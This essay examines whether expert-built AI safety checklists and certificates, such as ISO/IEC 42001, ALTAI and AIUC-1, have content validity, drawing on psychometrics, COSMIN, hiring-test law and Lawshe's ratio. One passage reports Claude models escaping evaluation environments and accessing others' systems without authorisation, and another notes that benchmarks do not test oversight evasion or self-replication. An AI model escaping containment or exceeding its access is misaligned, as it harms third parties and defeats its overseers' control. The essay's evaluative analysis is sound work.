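# Content validity of expert-built checklists used to certify AI systems as safe

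## What do AI safety checklists certify, and who relies on them?

An AI safety checklist is a list of requirements that an assessor uses to judge an AI system or the organisation behind it. Companies use these lists to assess themselves, accountants and certification firms use them to assess paying clients, and researchers use them to grade the laboratories that build the most advanced models. For nearly every list, a group of specialists had to agree on what to include.

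Each item on a checklist is a question, requirement or control that the assessor marks or scores. Some checklists keep the marks separate, while others combine them into an overall score, such as a percentage or a letter grade. During an audit, the assessor collects evidence for the marks by reading documents, interviewing staff and sometimes testing the system. Certification is a formal statement by an assessor that a system or organisation meets a stated set of requirements, and a certificate is the document that records it.

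An assessor can check directly whether a company meets a requirement such as keeping an incident log, but has to infer from signs whether the company's model is safe, much as a psychologist infers how depressed a patient is. Test designers call safety, trustworthiness and robustness constructs, meaning attributes that an instrument is supposed to measure but that nobody can observe directly. An incident log is only one possible sign of safety, and the people who write a checklist often choose which signs to include through a Delphi study. This is a survey of a chosen expert panel over several anonymous rounds, in which the organisers share the group's earlier answers with the panel between rounds.

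### The instruments and their objects

The lists now in use differ most in what the marks are about.

| Instrument | Who marks the items | What the marks describe |
|---|---|---|
| ALTAI | The team that builds or uses the system | One AI system, in the team's own view |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | The way an organisation manages its AI work |
| Fraunhofer's AI Assessment Catalogue | An assessor, from documentation and tests | One AI application in its place of use |
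| AIUC-1, with a SOC 2 examination | Auditors and technical testers | An AI agent and its vendor's controls |
| Rubrics for safety frameworks | Outside researchers | A developer's written policy |

The European Commission's expert group on AI published ALTAI, the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, in July 2020. A team answers questions under seven headings, from human oversight to accountability. Nobody outside the team checks the answers, and nobody issues a certificate. That suits the list's purpose, which is to make developers think about matters they might have skipped. A company can still show a customer the completed list, which looks official but contains only the company's assessment of itself.

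Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems published the AI Assessment Catalogue in 2021 for assessing individual AI applications. It covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each dimension, the developer first estimates how much damage a failure could do where the application will run. If the damage would be slight, the developer can justify skipping that dimension's detailed requirements. Otherwise, the developer sets targets, documents the measures for meeting them, and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. The requirements for a face-recognition lock therefore differ considerably from those for a film recommender.

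AIUC-1 dates from 2025 and covers AI agents, which act for a user with little supervision, for instance by answering customers or changing code. Its publisher, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), also works on insurance for such agents, so insurers are among the intended readers of the certificate. AIUC has partnered with the AICPA, the American accountants' institute that developed SOC 2. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant gives an opinion on whether a service provider's security controls meet the institute's criteria. The client can choose to include controls over other matters, such as confidentiality. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the joint offering adds AIUC-1's technical testing of the agent itself, with new tests every quarter. Desai heads Schellman, an audit firm that sells AI assurance, and has a commercial interest in the growth of this market.

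The pairing combines a SOC 2 opinion, which covers the vendor's controls, with a test result, which describes what an agent did when somebody tried to make it misbehave. The test result goes out of date when the vendor changes the underlying model. Quarterly retesting is a sensible response, but it updates results only for the tests on the list.

Rubrics for safety frameworks are the least direct check on the running system, because they grade a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most advanced models. In 2024 Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed seven criteria on which outside graders can mark such a policy from A to F. An A would mean that the graders found the policy credible and thought the company likely to follow it, but it would not measure how the model behaves.

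Even the word "safety" covers different things in these instruments. ALTAI groups it with technical robustness under one heading. The Fraunhofer catalogue combines it with security in one of six dimensions. In AIUC-1, safety is one of six areas and deals mostly with harmful outputs, while reliability and harm to society are separate areas. A buyer who compares two "safe" products may be comparing results on different constructs with the same name.

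### A certificate for the organisation, read as one for the product

ISO/IEC 42001 is an example of the gap between what an assessor certifies and what readers think was certified. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023 as a standard for AI management systems. A management system here is the set of policies, roles, procedures and reviews through which an organisation runs some part of its work, not software. The older ISO standards for quality and information security are also for management systems.

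To obtain a certificate, an organisation first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. It then assesses its risks and compares the measures it has chosen with an annex of 38 controls, recording which controls apply and why it left out the rest. An outside certification body, not ISO, audits the result and issues the certificate. The certificate usually lasts three years, and the certification body carries out shorter audits during that time.

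The control on verification and validation, the checks that a system does what its makers intended, is a good example of a checklist item. It requires the organisation to define and document its verification and validation measures and to specify criteria for using them, and an auditor can establish whether it has done so. The control sets no maximum error rate, and it could hardly set one, since the same standard has to serve a hospital, a bank and a maker of chatbots. Two companies can both satisfy it, one with a demanding test programme and the other with a modest but well-documented one.

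Certifiers know that people mistake certification of a management system for certification of a product. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, bars clients from putting the certification mark on a product or its packaging, or using it in any other way that suggests the product itself conforms. The rule would be unnecessary if no client were tempted to do this. But it only covers how clients use the mark. It doesn't prevent a purchasing manager from seeing "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on a vendor's website and taking it to mean that the vendor's AI is safe.

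Desai describes the same mistake from the auditor's side: an evaluator accepts a narrow scope that leaves out major risks and reports favourably, and customers take the limited finding for approval of the whole system. Desai is warning from experience and does not count how many buyers make this mistake. The warning deserves some weight because it goes against the interests of anyone who relies on a vague impression to sell certificates.

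Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Those disclosures do not show that the auditors erred. A company can run its AI work in an orderly way and still train a model that does something its staff failed to foresee, and the standard requires the company to investigate and correct such failures. However, anyone who had read the certificate as a statement about Claude's behaviour would have had reason to feel misled.

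### The people who rely on the result

Buyers are the most obvious readers of safety assessments. Desai argues that executives who choose AI vendors need to know who made the assessment, which safeguards it covered and what it left out, because these details affect what they buy and where they deploy it. Directors use assessments to supervise managers. Insurers want to know how likely a claim is. Officials may treat an audit as evidence that a company has obeyed the law.

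The public also relies on assessments, mostly without seeing them. After six companies signed the safety accord described below, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said its purpose was to assure Americans that the companies' technology was trustworthy, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). That claim is much broader than "these controls operated as described", and it is addressed to people who will not read the scope statement.

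These readers need different things from the same document. A bank that wants a customer-service agent cares whether it will leak account details or invent refund policies. A government official may care whether a system could help someone make biological weapons, which matters little for the bank's purpose. So whether a checklist covers safety can be judged only for a particular system, a particular use and a particular decision that the result is meant to inform.

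### Why audits are spreading now

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes the developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for AI.) Mascellino describes its four layers. Companies should have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should check this too. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and see that the company fixes any problems they reveal.

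The accord leaves the outside assessment almost undefined. Desai points out that it does not specify who is qualified to make the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Companies also appear to be free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", while President Trump called the accord morally binding.

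*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the six companies undertook to form an internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can meet every deadline and still hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards that the auditor would presumably audit against. Whoever writes those standards will decide much of what a favourable audit report can mean.

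A new industry body may take over some of that writing. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information. The plan is modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The new body would reportedly set rules for how laboratories test models before release and report safety incidents, as well as requirements for certifying outside auditors. The laboratories had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. If the plan goes ahead as reported, the companies being audited will have founded the body that sets the standards for certifying their auditors.

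American states have meanwhile begun to put audits into law. The fullest account comes from Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by an advocacy group that gave advice on the Illinois bill and testified on the Californian ones:

- In Illinois, under SB 315, developers of the most advanced models must undergo an independent audit every year. They must also publish a framework for catastrophic risk and update it annually.
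- California's SB 813 sets up working groups to write standards for independent verification organisations, the firms that would carry out audits. Under AB 1405, nobody may offer or conduct an AI audit in the state without first joining a public register.
- Virginia's HB 797 instructs a legislative commission to study how the state might license such auditors.

The Coalition compares these auditors to the accounting firms that sign off on company accounts, but AI auditing is less developed than the comparison suggests. Financial auditors work from detailed accounting standards, while California has only now asked working groups to start drafting standards for AI. The Coalition also describes the auditor's job as verifying that a company follows the law and its safety protocols, which does not include judging whether the protocols are good enough.

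An earlier Californian law, SB 53 of 2025, divides responsibility in the same way. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) explains that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies have the power to verify their claims. Ziosi concludes that California will still need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. In Congress, Rep. Obernolte's office has drafted a *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which includes a section on audits by independent verification organisations.

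The European Union instead uses product law. Under the EU AI Act of 2024, the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, must complete a conformity assessment before putting the system on the market. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider carries out this assessment itself. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems, as well as products that already needed external inspection, such as many medical devices. General-purpose models fall under separate rules and need no conformity assessment of their own, so the procedure applies to the most advanced models only when someone builds them into a high-risk system.

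The detailed requirements are to come from harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The committee drafting the standards fell behind schedule. A draft standard on quality management, prEN 18286, went out for public comment in October 2025, and in November the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, which the Act had set for August 2026, because of the delay. The committee drafted its own text even though ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing an organisation, already existed. The Act concerns the risk that a particular product poses to people's health, safety and rights, and following a standard for running an organisation well does not settle whether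 that risk is acceptable.

### From "all items met" to "safe"

When a competent and honest auditor marks every item on a checklist as met, this establishes that the system or organisation met those requirements on particular dates. A reader who concludes that the system is safe also assumes that the items together cover what safety requires of that system in that use. The auditor did not test this assumption and is not normally hired to. It rests on the judgement of the people who wrote the checklist.

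Experts can only list the risks they have thought of. The accord's signatories promised that their models would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Mascellino notes that this language followed a run of disclosures from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. A model capable of breaking out of its test environment might well have met every requirement on a checklist written a few years earlier.

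Certifiers can argue that a certificate attests only to conformity and measures nothing, so the assessor is not to blame if a reader mistakes it for a measurement. This defense is strong when the certificate lists its requirements and nothing more. It is weaker when the seller, the signatory or the legislature presents the certificate to the public as grounds for trust, because those readers care about conformity only as a sign of something else. They infer that a system is safe because it met every item on the checklist, and that inference needs separate evidence.

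## What does content validity mean, and does it apply to a safety certificate?

Health researchers face the same problem with questionnaires. They add up a patient's answers, call the total a measure of depression or fatigue, and then have to show that the questions cover what those words mean. Among other things, they have to show content validity, which is the degree to which an instrument's items adequately reflect the construct for a stated use. *COSMIN methodology for evaluating the content validity of patient-reported outcome measures* (Terwee, Prinsen and colleagues, 2018) divides content validity into three parts. The items should be relevant to the construct, the set should be comprehensive, and the people who use the items should understand them as intended.

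### Relevant items, missing items and stray items

Suppose a bank wants a safety certificate for its customer-service agent. A checklist item on whether the agent can reveal one customer's account details to another is clearly relevant. An item on whether the vendor has published AI principles probably isn't, since a vendor can publish good principles and still sell an agent that reveals customers' details.

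Many items are harder to judge because their relevance depends on how the construct is defined. Terwee and colleagues give the example of "I have energy", which might belong in a fatigue questionnaire as a reversed item or might measure vitality, a slightly different construct. The bank would have the same difficulty with an item on whether its agent understands all accents equally well. The item belongs if the checklist's writers count fairness as part of safety, which they have to decide before anyone can sensibly rate it.

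Comprehensiveness is a property of the whole set of items. A checklist with forty relevant items on privacy and offensive language would still have a gap if none covered an attacker who hides instructions in an email to make the agent transfer money. Test designers call this gap construct under-representation. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers test AI models. Researchers compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the EU AI Act's list of model capabilities. Of the coverage relevant to the regulation, 61.6% concerned hallucination, the tendency to state falsehoods as fact, and 31.2% concerned reliable performance. No question dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, so a certifier who put them all to a model would have learned nothing about whether it would escape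 its operators' control.

The opposite fault is construct-irrelevant content, meaning items that affect the score but do not belong to the construct. Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), pointed out that such content can raise or lower a score. An item that requires a policy signed by a standing committee lowers the score of a five-person firm with no committees, however carefully its engineers test their agent. Other items can be passed without the ability they are meant to measure. Caban reports that agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks in one benchmark. A vendor can similarly raise its checklist score by buying good policy templates.

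Comprehensibility problems are harder to notice. For the item "Is human oversight adequate?", one auditor may accept an employee who can switch the agent off, while another may expect someone to approve every refund. Their marks then mean different things, even though both auditors answered honestly.

### Looking right, agreeing and predicting

Face validity is the impression that an instrument suits its purpose. It helps persuade people to use the instrument, but it comes from a glance at the items included, which may not reveal what is missing. For example, a checklist can look thorough to a board of directors and still omit an attack that empties an account.

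Reliability is the consistency of the marks. If two auditors assess the same agent and agree on every item, the checklist has good inter-rater reliability, but both auditors may have assessed the wrong things. Terwee and colleagues warn that researchers can measure an incomplete or incorrect construct very reliably. Cronbach's alpha, a common statistic for how closely the items in a questionnaire are related, doesn't detect this problem either, because it describes only the items included in the questionnaire. Caban makes a similar point about AI tests that use simulated customers, noting that graders can agree perfectly about conversations that no real customer would have.

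Criterion evidence comes from outside the checklist. For example, a researcher might check whether certified agents leak less data than uncertified ones over the following year. If they do, that is a strong reason to use the certificate, but it doesn't show which items were responsible for the result or whether the list covered rarer harms that happened not to occur that year. Nobody wants to wait for catastrophic outcomes, so judgments about those risks have to rely more on the content of the list.

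Terwee and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration recommends establishing a questionnaire's content validity before its other properties. If an important topic is missing, statistics on the remaining items will not make up for the omission.

### Validity belongs to the interpretation

Older textbooks treated content, criterion and construct validity as three separate kinds, and a test designer could pick whichever was most convenient. Messick rejected this division and treated validity as a single judgement about how well evidence and theory support the meaning people give to a score and the actions they base on it, so a test is not valid or invalid in itself. Content is one of six aspects of that judgement. The other five are the processes that produce the answers, how the scoring combines them, how far results generalise, how scores relate to other measures, and the consequences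 of using the scores.

Even a complete list of items can fail on two of these aspects. One requires the scoring to match what is known about the construct. An ordinary total lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. That may be fair in an algebra test, where a student who is poor at fractions can be good at graphs. It is much harder to defend when an AI agent scores 95% because its documentation is excellent and fails only on security, because strangers can make it transfer money.

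In Messick's account, consequences count against an instrument's validity when a fault in the instrument causes them. A checklist that gives credit for having committees is at fault if small firms fail because they have none. But if they fail because they test their agents badly, the checklist may be working properly, even if legislators dislike the effect on competition.

Three American associations have jointly published the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* since 1966. They released the current edition in 2014 and made it free to read in 2021, according to *Testing Standards*, a page from one of the three, the National Council on Measurement in Education. The *Standards* follow the unified view so strictly that they use "evidence based on test content" instead of "content validity". Health researchers and employment lawyers still use the older term, which is convenient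 as long as nobody treats good content as proof that a whole interpretation is sound.

The *Standards* also make a test's developer responsible for supporting the interpretations it recommends and for cautioning users against likely ones that lack support. A user who interprets the scores in a new way has to justify that interpretation. Applied to AI, these rules give duties to both the certifier and the purchasing manager who reads an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as a statement about a product.

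Michael Kane, an American measurement theorist, turned this general view into a procedure. The evaluator writes down the proposed use of a score, lists the assumptions that lead from the score to the use, and looks for evidence on each, starting with the doubtful ones. Messick describes how Kane applied it in 1992 to a test that placed students in either remedial algebra or calculus. Kane found seven assumptions to check. For the bank that wants to buy a "safe" agent, the chain might run like this:

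1. The auditor marked the items accurately, and another auditor would have given much the same marks.
2. The items cover the failures that matter in the bank's use of the agent.
3. The scoring does not let good marks hide a serious failure.
4. The agent that the bank will run behaves like the one that the auditor assessed.
5. Agents with good marks do less harm than agents with poor ones.

Content validity concerns the second step. Each step needs its own evidence, so a superb audit cannot make up for a poor list. Messick criticized the procedure because the argument may itself be incomplete. Kane left the scoring step out of his own example and did not examine whether a student's strength in some algebra skills should make up for weakness in others. The writer of an argument can forget an assumption in the same way that experts can leave a risk off a checklist.

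### COSMIN, a standard for judging content

Terwee and colleagues produced a more detailed procedure for assessing content validity alone. It is part of COSMIN, a set of consensus-based standards for choosing health measurement instruments, and it applies to questionnaires in which patients report their own symptoms or abilities. Reviewers use it to decide which of several existing questionnaires to trust.

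It has ten criteria for good content. Five concern relevance: whether the items suit the construct, the patients and the context of use, and whether the answer options and the recall period (such as the past week or the past year) are appropriate. One concerns comprehensiveness, or whether the questionnaire includes all key concepts. The other four concern comprehensibility. Two of these are whether patients understand the instructions as intended and whether they understand the items and answer options as intended. For the other two, reviewers check that the wording is appropriate and that the answers fit the questions.

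Only one criterion in ten covers missing content. But reviewers rate relevance, comprehensiveness and comprehensibility separately before they reach an overall rating, so five good marks for relevance do not outweigh one bad mark for a missing concept. Reviewers also grade the quality of the evidence behind each rating, from high to very low. These grades can show that a questionnaire was rated comprehensive on weak evidence, which a pass mark alone would not.

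Reviewers use a "worst score counts" rule to judge the quality of a study that developed or tested a questionnaire. They rate each part of the study's method as very good, adequate, doubtful or inadequate, and the lowest rating becomes the overall rating for that set of standards. The rule applies to the study's methods, not to the ten criteria. Terwee and colleagues chose it because good features of a study cannot compensate for poor ones. For example, careful transcription does not make up for interviewing the wrong patients.

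These COSMIN standards came from a Delphi study, the same method that often supplies the items for AI checklists. The organisers drafted proposals from the literature and invited 340 people to rate them on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and 159 experts from 21 countries took part. The panel accepted a proposal when at least 67% agreed or strongly agreed with it, and the organisers revised and resubmitted the rest.

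| Round | Participants | Issues under discussion | Issues that reached consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 158 | 78 | 65 |
| 2 | 122 | 71 | 71 |
| 3 | 84 | 18 | 17 |
| 4 | 69 | 6 | 6 |

The steering committee did not always follow the panel's vote. The panel had agreed that comprehensiveness did not apply to item banks, which are large sets of questions from which researchers draw a selection. When members of the committee tried the method, they concluded that an item bank could also miss what matters to patients, and the committee overturned the panel's decision. The committee also removed standards for asking professionals whether a questionnaire is comprehensible, because patients are the ones who have to understand it.

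The COSMIN standard for judging expert-built lists is itself an expert-built list, with the usual weaknesses of a Delphi study, including a panel that nearly halved by round 3. Of the participants who described their experience in round 1, 82% had already used an earlier COSMIN checklist, so they were unlikely to be hostile to the approach. Most of the criteria, however, have better support than the votes of 67% of a panel. A questionnaire with a missing concept clearly misleads its users, and the committee had a good argument when it overruled the panel on item banks. Criteria that involve matters of degree depend more on the vote. One example is the requirement that at least seven patients or professionals assess a questionnaire before a study can earn the top rating for number of participants, and there is little reason to apply that figure to AI.

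### Six questions for an AI checklist

COSMIN's reasoning also applies to AI checklists, and it yields six questions that a buyer, regulator or researcher can ask a checklist's developers.

1. *Have the authors defined the construct for a stated system and use?* COSMIN requires a clear description of the construct, the target population and the context of use. "Trustworthy AI" names no system and no use. "Unlikely to disclose customer data or make unauthorised payments when deployed in retail banking" gives a reviewer something to compare the items with.
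2. *Where did the items come from?* A good developer of a fatigue questionnaire interviews people who are fatigued. The authors of an AI checklist could draw on incident reports, the people who operate the systems, the people whom the systems affect, and professional attackers. Items copied from older standards inherit whatever those standards missed.
3. *Did outsiders rate the relevance of the items?* Authors tend to find their own items relevant. Under COSMIN, both patients and professionals should rate relevance, and a survey is adequate for this only if they consider each item separately. General approval of the whole list is not enough.
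4. *Did anyone search for missing content?* Raters who see only the existing items may never think about the rest. Asking them what is missing helps, but someone has to sort the replies, because, as Terwee and colleagues observe, patients also suggest variations on existing items and parts of other constructs.
5. *Do users read the items as the authors meant them?* Researchers check this in cognitive interviews, in which a person answers an item and explains what they took it to mean. For an AI checklist the interviewees should include the auditors who mark the items and the staff who supply the evidence. COSMIN gives a study a doubtful rating if it relied on a survey alone for this.
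6. *Do the authors revalidate the list when systems change?* COSMIN's panellists argued that researchers who take a questionnaire to a new population should evaluate its content again. A model that has learned to browse the web and spend money is, for this purpose, a new population.

In medicine, Terwee and colleagues regard patients as the primary experts, because patients know what their own fatigue is like. AI safety has no equivalent group. Customers know when an agent has insulted them, and security staff know how intruders behave, but nobody has overseen a system much more capable than any that exists. The second and fourth questions are therefore harder to answer well for the most advanced models than for a customer-service agent, and sometimes the answer should be "we don't know."

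### The case that a certificate measures nothing

A certifier could argue that content validity is a concept for tests and does not apply to certification. A requirement is a rule, and an auditor checks whether the organisation has followed it. Nobody is estimating a hidden quantity, so there is no construct for the items to under-represent. On this view, people who write a standard are more like legislators than test designers. They decide what to require, and their authority comes from a recognised procedure and public consultation. House wiring is inspected in the same way, against a code that nobody expects to be backed by a psychometric study.

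The argument fits ISO/IEC 42001 fairly well, since an organisation can meet the standard's requirements even if they are badly chosen. Some requirements are also justified for reasons unrelated to measurement. For example, if the law requires a company to register its system, an item on registration belongs in a legal audit even if registered systems are no safer than others.

Messick would answer that "score" has a very wide meaning in validity theory. It covers any summary of what an assessor has observed, qualitative or numerical, whether the assessor observed a person, an object or an institution. A pass awarded to a company can therefore be a score, so validity theory isn't limited to exam candidates and patients. However, a certifier who claims only that the company met 38 requirements still needs no evidence beyond proof that it met them.

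Homeowners take a wiring inspector's signature to mean that the house is unlikely to burn down. They are broadly right, because engineers have studied what current and heat do to cables and have revised the code after fires. That work had already established what the inspector should check. Most items on AI checklists do not yet have a comparable record, so a reader who trusts an AI certificate to the same degree is relying on evidence from another field.

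### Items that reflect safety and items that compose it

The certifier could make the more technical argument that much of psychometrics assumes items reflect a construct, but that the items on a safety checklist don't reflect one. Fatigue makes people need naps and lose concentration, so their answers on a fatigue questionnaire rise and fall together, and a researcher can drop one question from a long list without changing what the list measures. But no hidden quantity called safety causes a company to have access controls, incident logs and human oversight, and a company can be excellent at one and poor at another. These look more like parts that make up safety, as income, education and occupation make up social status.

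If that is right, some psychometric tools are no longer useful. A low Cronbach's alpha, for example, is no criticism of a checklist whose items have no reason to correlate. But the choice of items then matters more. Dropping one of twenty fatigue questions only makes the measure of fatigue slightly less precise, whereas dropping security from a composite of AI safety changes what "safe" means on the certificate. When every part is necessary, it also makes more sense to score a system by its worst mark than by its average.

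A certifier can avoid the question of content validity by defining "safe" as "meets these items", which makes the list complete by definition. But then a buyer learns nothing from the word "safe" that isn't already in the list, and a label such as "meets AIUC-1" would be more accurate.

Many items are neither symptoms of safety nor parts of it. An incident log, for example, is a safeguard. Checklist writers expect it to reduce harm because people who record failures can learn from them. Experts can judge whether that expectation is plausible, but only criterion evidence or an experiment can show whether the safeguard works.

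### Licences and hiring tests

Professional licensing is closer to AI certification than a fatigue questionnaire is, because strangers also rely on its pass-or-fail result. Mark Raymond, who writes on the content of credentialing examinations, explains that licensing is meant to protect the public, and that the examination is meant to verify that candidates have the knowledge, skills and abilities necessary for the work.

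Examiners justify an examination's content with a job or practice analysis, in which they list the tasks practitioners perform and collect ratings of how often each task comes up and how much harm a mistake could do. They use the results to decide how many questions each area should get. Experts then assign the questions to the areas and judge whether the set is representative. If a nursing examination left out drug doses, a critic could use the practice analysis to show that nurses calculate them every day.

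An equivalent for an AI agent would begin with a study of its work: which tasks the bank gives it, which accounts and tools it can reach, what goes wrong, and how serious each failure is. There would then be a documented reason for every item and for the space given to each topic. This is difficult for general-purpose models because they have no single job. A vendor may also give an agent new abilities between audits, whereas the nurse's job changes more slowly.

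Professional credentialing organisations typically require education and experience as well as an examination, according to *Educational Measurement* (2026), although many certifications have no education or experience requirement. A new nurse has spent months working under supervision before anyone relies on the examination result. An AI vendor can also offer a supervised trial, but if the certificate does not require one, the checklist alone has to provide the evidence that a trial would have given.

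Raymond adds that licences are usually compulsory and certificates voluntary, but not always. Radiologic technologists take a voluntary certification test that some American states then require for a licence. Similarly, a voluntary AI standard may start as a list of good practice, but within a few years companies may have to meet it to sell their systems because insurers or government buyers insist on it.

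American employment law covers when content validity is enough to justify a hiring test. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, set out how employers should justify tests that disadvantage a racial, ethnic or sex group. An employer can rely on content validity to the extent that the test is a representative sample of the job, as a typing test is for a typist, and a job analysis has to identify the important work behaviours. Tests of knowledge, skills and abilities can also qualify if the employer defines each one in terms of observable work and shows that the job requires it.

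The Guidelines say that a content strategy "is not appropriate" for procedures that "purport to measure traits or constructs", such as intelligence, common sense, judgment and leadership. An expert panel's agreement that a questionnaire looks like a good test of leadership would therefore not be enough to validate it. Content validity also cannot be the sole or primary support for a test that rests on inferences about mental processes. The further a test departs from the actual work, the more the employer needs other evidence.

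A trial in which attackers try to make the bank's agent move money with its real tools and permissions is like a work sample, and experts can judge fairly directly whether the trial represents the job. Trustworthiness and alignment are more like leadership, so a checklist that claims to establish them would need evidence from behaviour and outcomes, however good its panel. The analogy is limited because the Guidelines apply to employers' decisions about people, and no court has any reason to apply them to a software certificate.

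The guidelines are also losing their force in American law. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that they were unconstitutional because they pressed employers towards racial discrimination by making them liable for unequal outcomes regardless of intent. The federal personnel office then removed references to the guidelines from its hiring rules but kept the requirement that employment practices rest on sound job analysis (OPM, 2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, and the law firm Ogletree reported that the commission's agenda projected final action for November 2026. The legal dispute is about liability for unequal outcomes, so it doesn't affect the reasoning that a sample of work can be more direct evidence about the work than a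 list of opinions can be about a trait.

### Which claims escape the objection

Whether a certificate needs content validity depends on the sentence that someone wants it to support.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The organisation met the listed requirements on these dates | An accurate audit |
| The agent withstood these 200 attacks in March | An accurate record of the tests |
| The agent can withstand attacks of this kind | Tests that represent the attacks it will face |
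| The developer's safety policy deserves an A | Criteria that cover what makes a policy credible, and graders who agree |
| The agent is safe for this use | Items that cover the relevant risks, and evidence from behaviour and outcomes |

The criticism does not apply to the first two claims, so a certifier who makes only those does not need to run a Delphi study. The other three claims go beyond what the assessor observed. Replacing a numerical score with a pass mark does not solve this, because readers draw the same conclusion from either.

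The *Standards* state that nearly all tests leave out something some users would want, and that a test with gaps may be adequate for some purposes. A checklist that covers data leaks and unauthorised payments could be a sensible basis for the bank's purchase even if it ignores biological weapons. The certificate should then name the two risks it covers.

Legal presumptions are an awkward middle case. Under the EU AI Act's presumption for harmonised standards, a provider does not have to prove that a standard's items cover health, safety and rights, but the presumption does not make the items any more complete. The burden falls on the committee that chose the items and the Commission that accepts its work, so they are the ones who should answer the six questions.

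## How do experts' ratings of items become a validity figure?

To show that outsiders find a checklist's items relevant, its developers can ask a panel of experts to rate them, count the favourable ratings and publish the result as a validity figure. Two common ways of calculating this figure can lead to opposite conclusions from the same ratings, and neither offers much protection against a panel that approves of everything.

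An invented example shows how the methods work. Suppose the authors of a checklist for banks' AI agents draft the item "The agent cannot make a payment above a set limit unless a named employee approves it". They send it to ten experts, and eight respond favourably. (The item and the votes are both made up.)

### Counting "essential" votes

Charles Lawshe, an American psychologist who specialised in assessing job performance, published one of the earliest methods for turning experts' ratings into a validity figure in 1975. Civil rights laws and court cases had recently put employers' tests under scrutiny. Lawshe feared that if psychologists could not agree on what counted as evidence of content validity, the courts would decide for them, as Wilson, Pan and Schumsky (2012) recount in *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio*.

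In Lawshe's method, each expert marks an item as "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary". The content validity ratio (CVR) compares the number of "essential" votes with half the panel:

CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2)

Here nₑ is the number of experts who call the item essential, and N is the size of the panel. The ratio is 1 if all the experts call the item essential, 0 if half do and −1 if none do. If eight of the ten experts call the payment item essential, its CVR is (8 − 5)/5 = 0.60.

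So far this only restates the "80%". Lawshe's more useful contribution was a table of minimum values, which a colleague, Lowell Schipper, had calculated. The values are based on imagining that the experts have no opinion and each toss a coin to decide whether to vote "essential". An item passes only if the chance of coin tosses producing at least as many "essential" votes as it received is 5% or less.

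Ten coins can fall in 1,024 equally likely ways. At least eight come up heads in 56 of them, or 5.5%, which is just over the limit. At least nine come up heads in 11 of them, or 1.1%. The payment item therefore needs nine votes, which is a CVR of 0.80, and fails with eight.

Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe’s content validity ratio*, calculated these exact probabilities for every panel size from 5 to 40. A selection shows how the requirement changes:

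| Experts on the panel | "Essential" votes needed | Share of the panel | Lowest passing CVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 8 | 7 | 88% | 0.75 |
| 9 | 8 | 89% | 0.78 |
| 10 | 9 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 12 | 10 | 83% | 0.67 |
| 13 | 10 | 77% | 0.54 |
| 14 | 11 | 79% | 0.57 |
| 40 | 26 | 65% | 0.30 |

The required share of votes falls unevenly as panels grow because votes are whole numbers. An item needs ten votes to pass with a panel of either 12 or 13, so recruiting a thirteenth expert makes it easier to pass. Ayre and Scally suggest that researchers consider this when they choose a panel size. Checklist authors who wanted to keep their items could use the same table to choose a size that makes passing easier.

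### The dispute over the minimum values

Schipper and Lawshe both died without explaining how Schipper had calculated the original table of minimum CVRs. Larger panels generally need a lower CVR, but the minimum in Schipper's table rises from 0.75 for eight experts to 0.78 for nine. Wilson and colleagues suspected an error, perhaps in typesetting, and tried to reconstruct the table to correct it.

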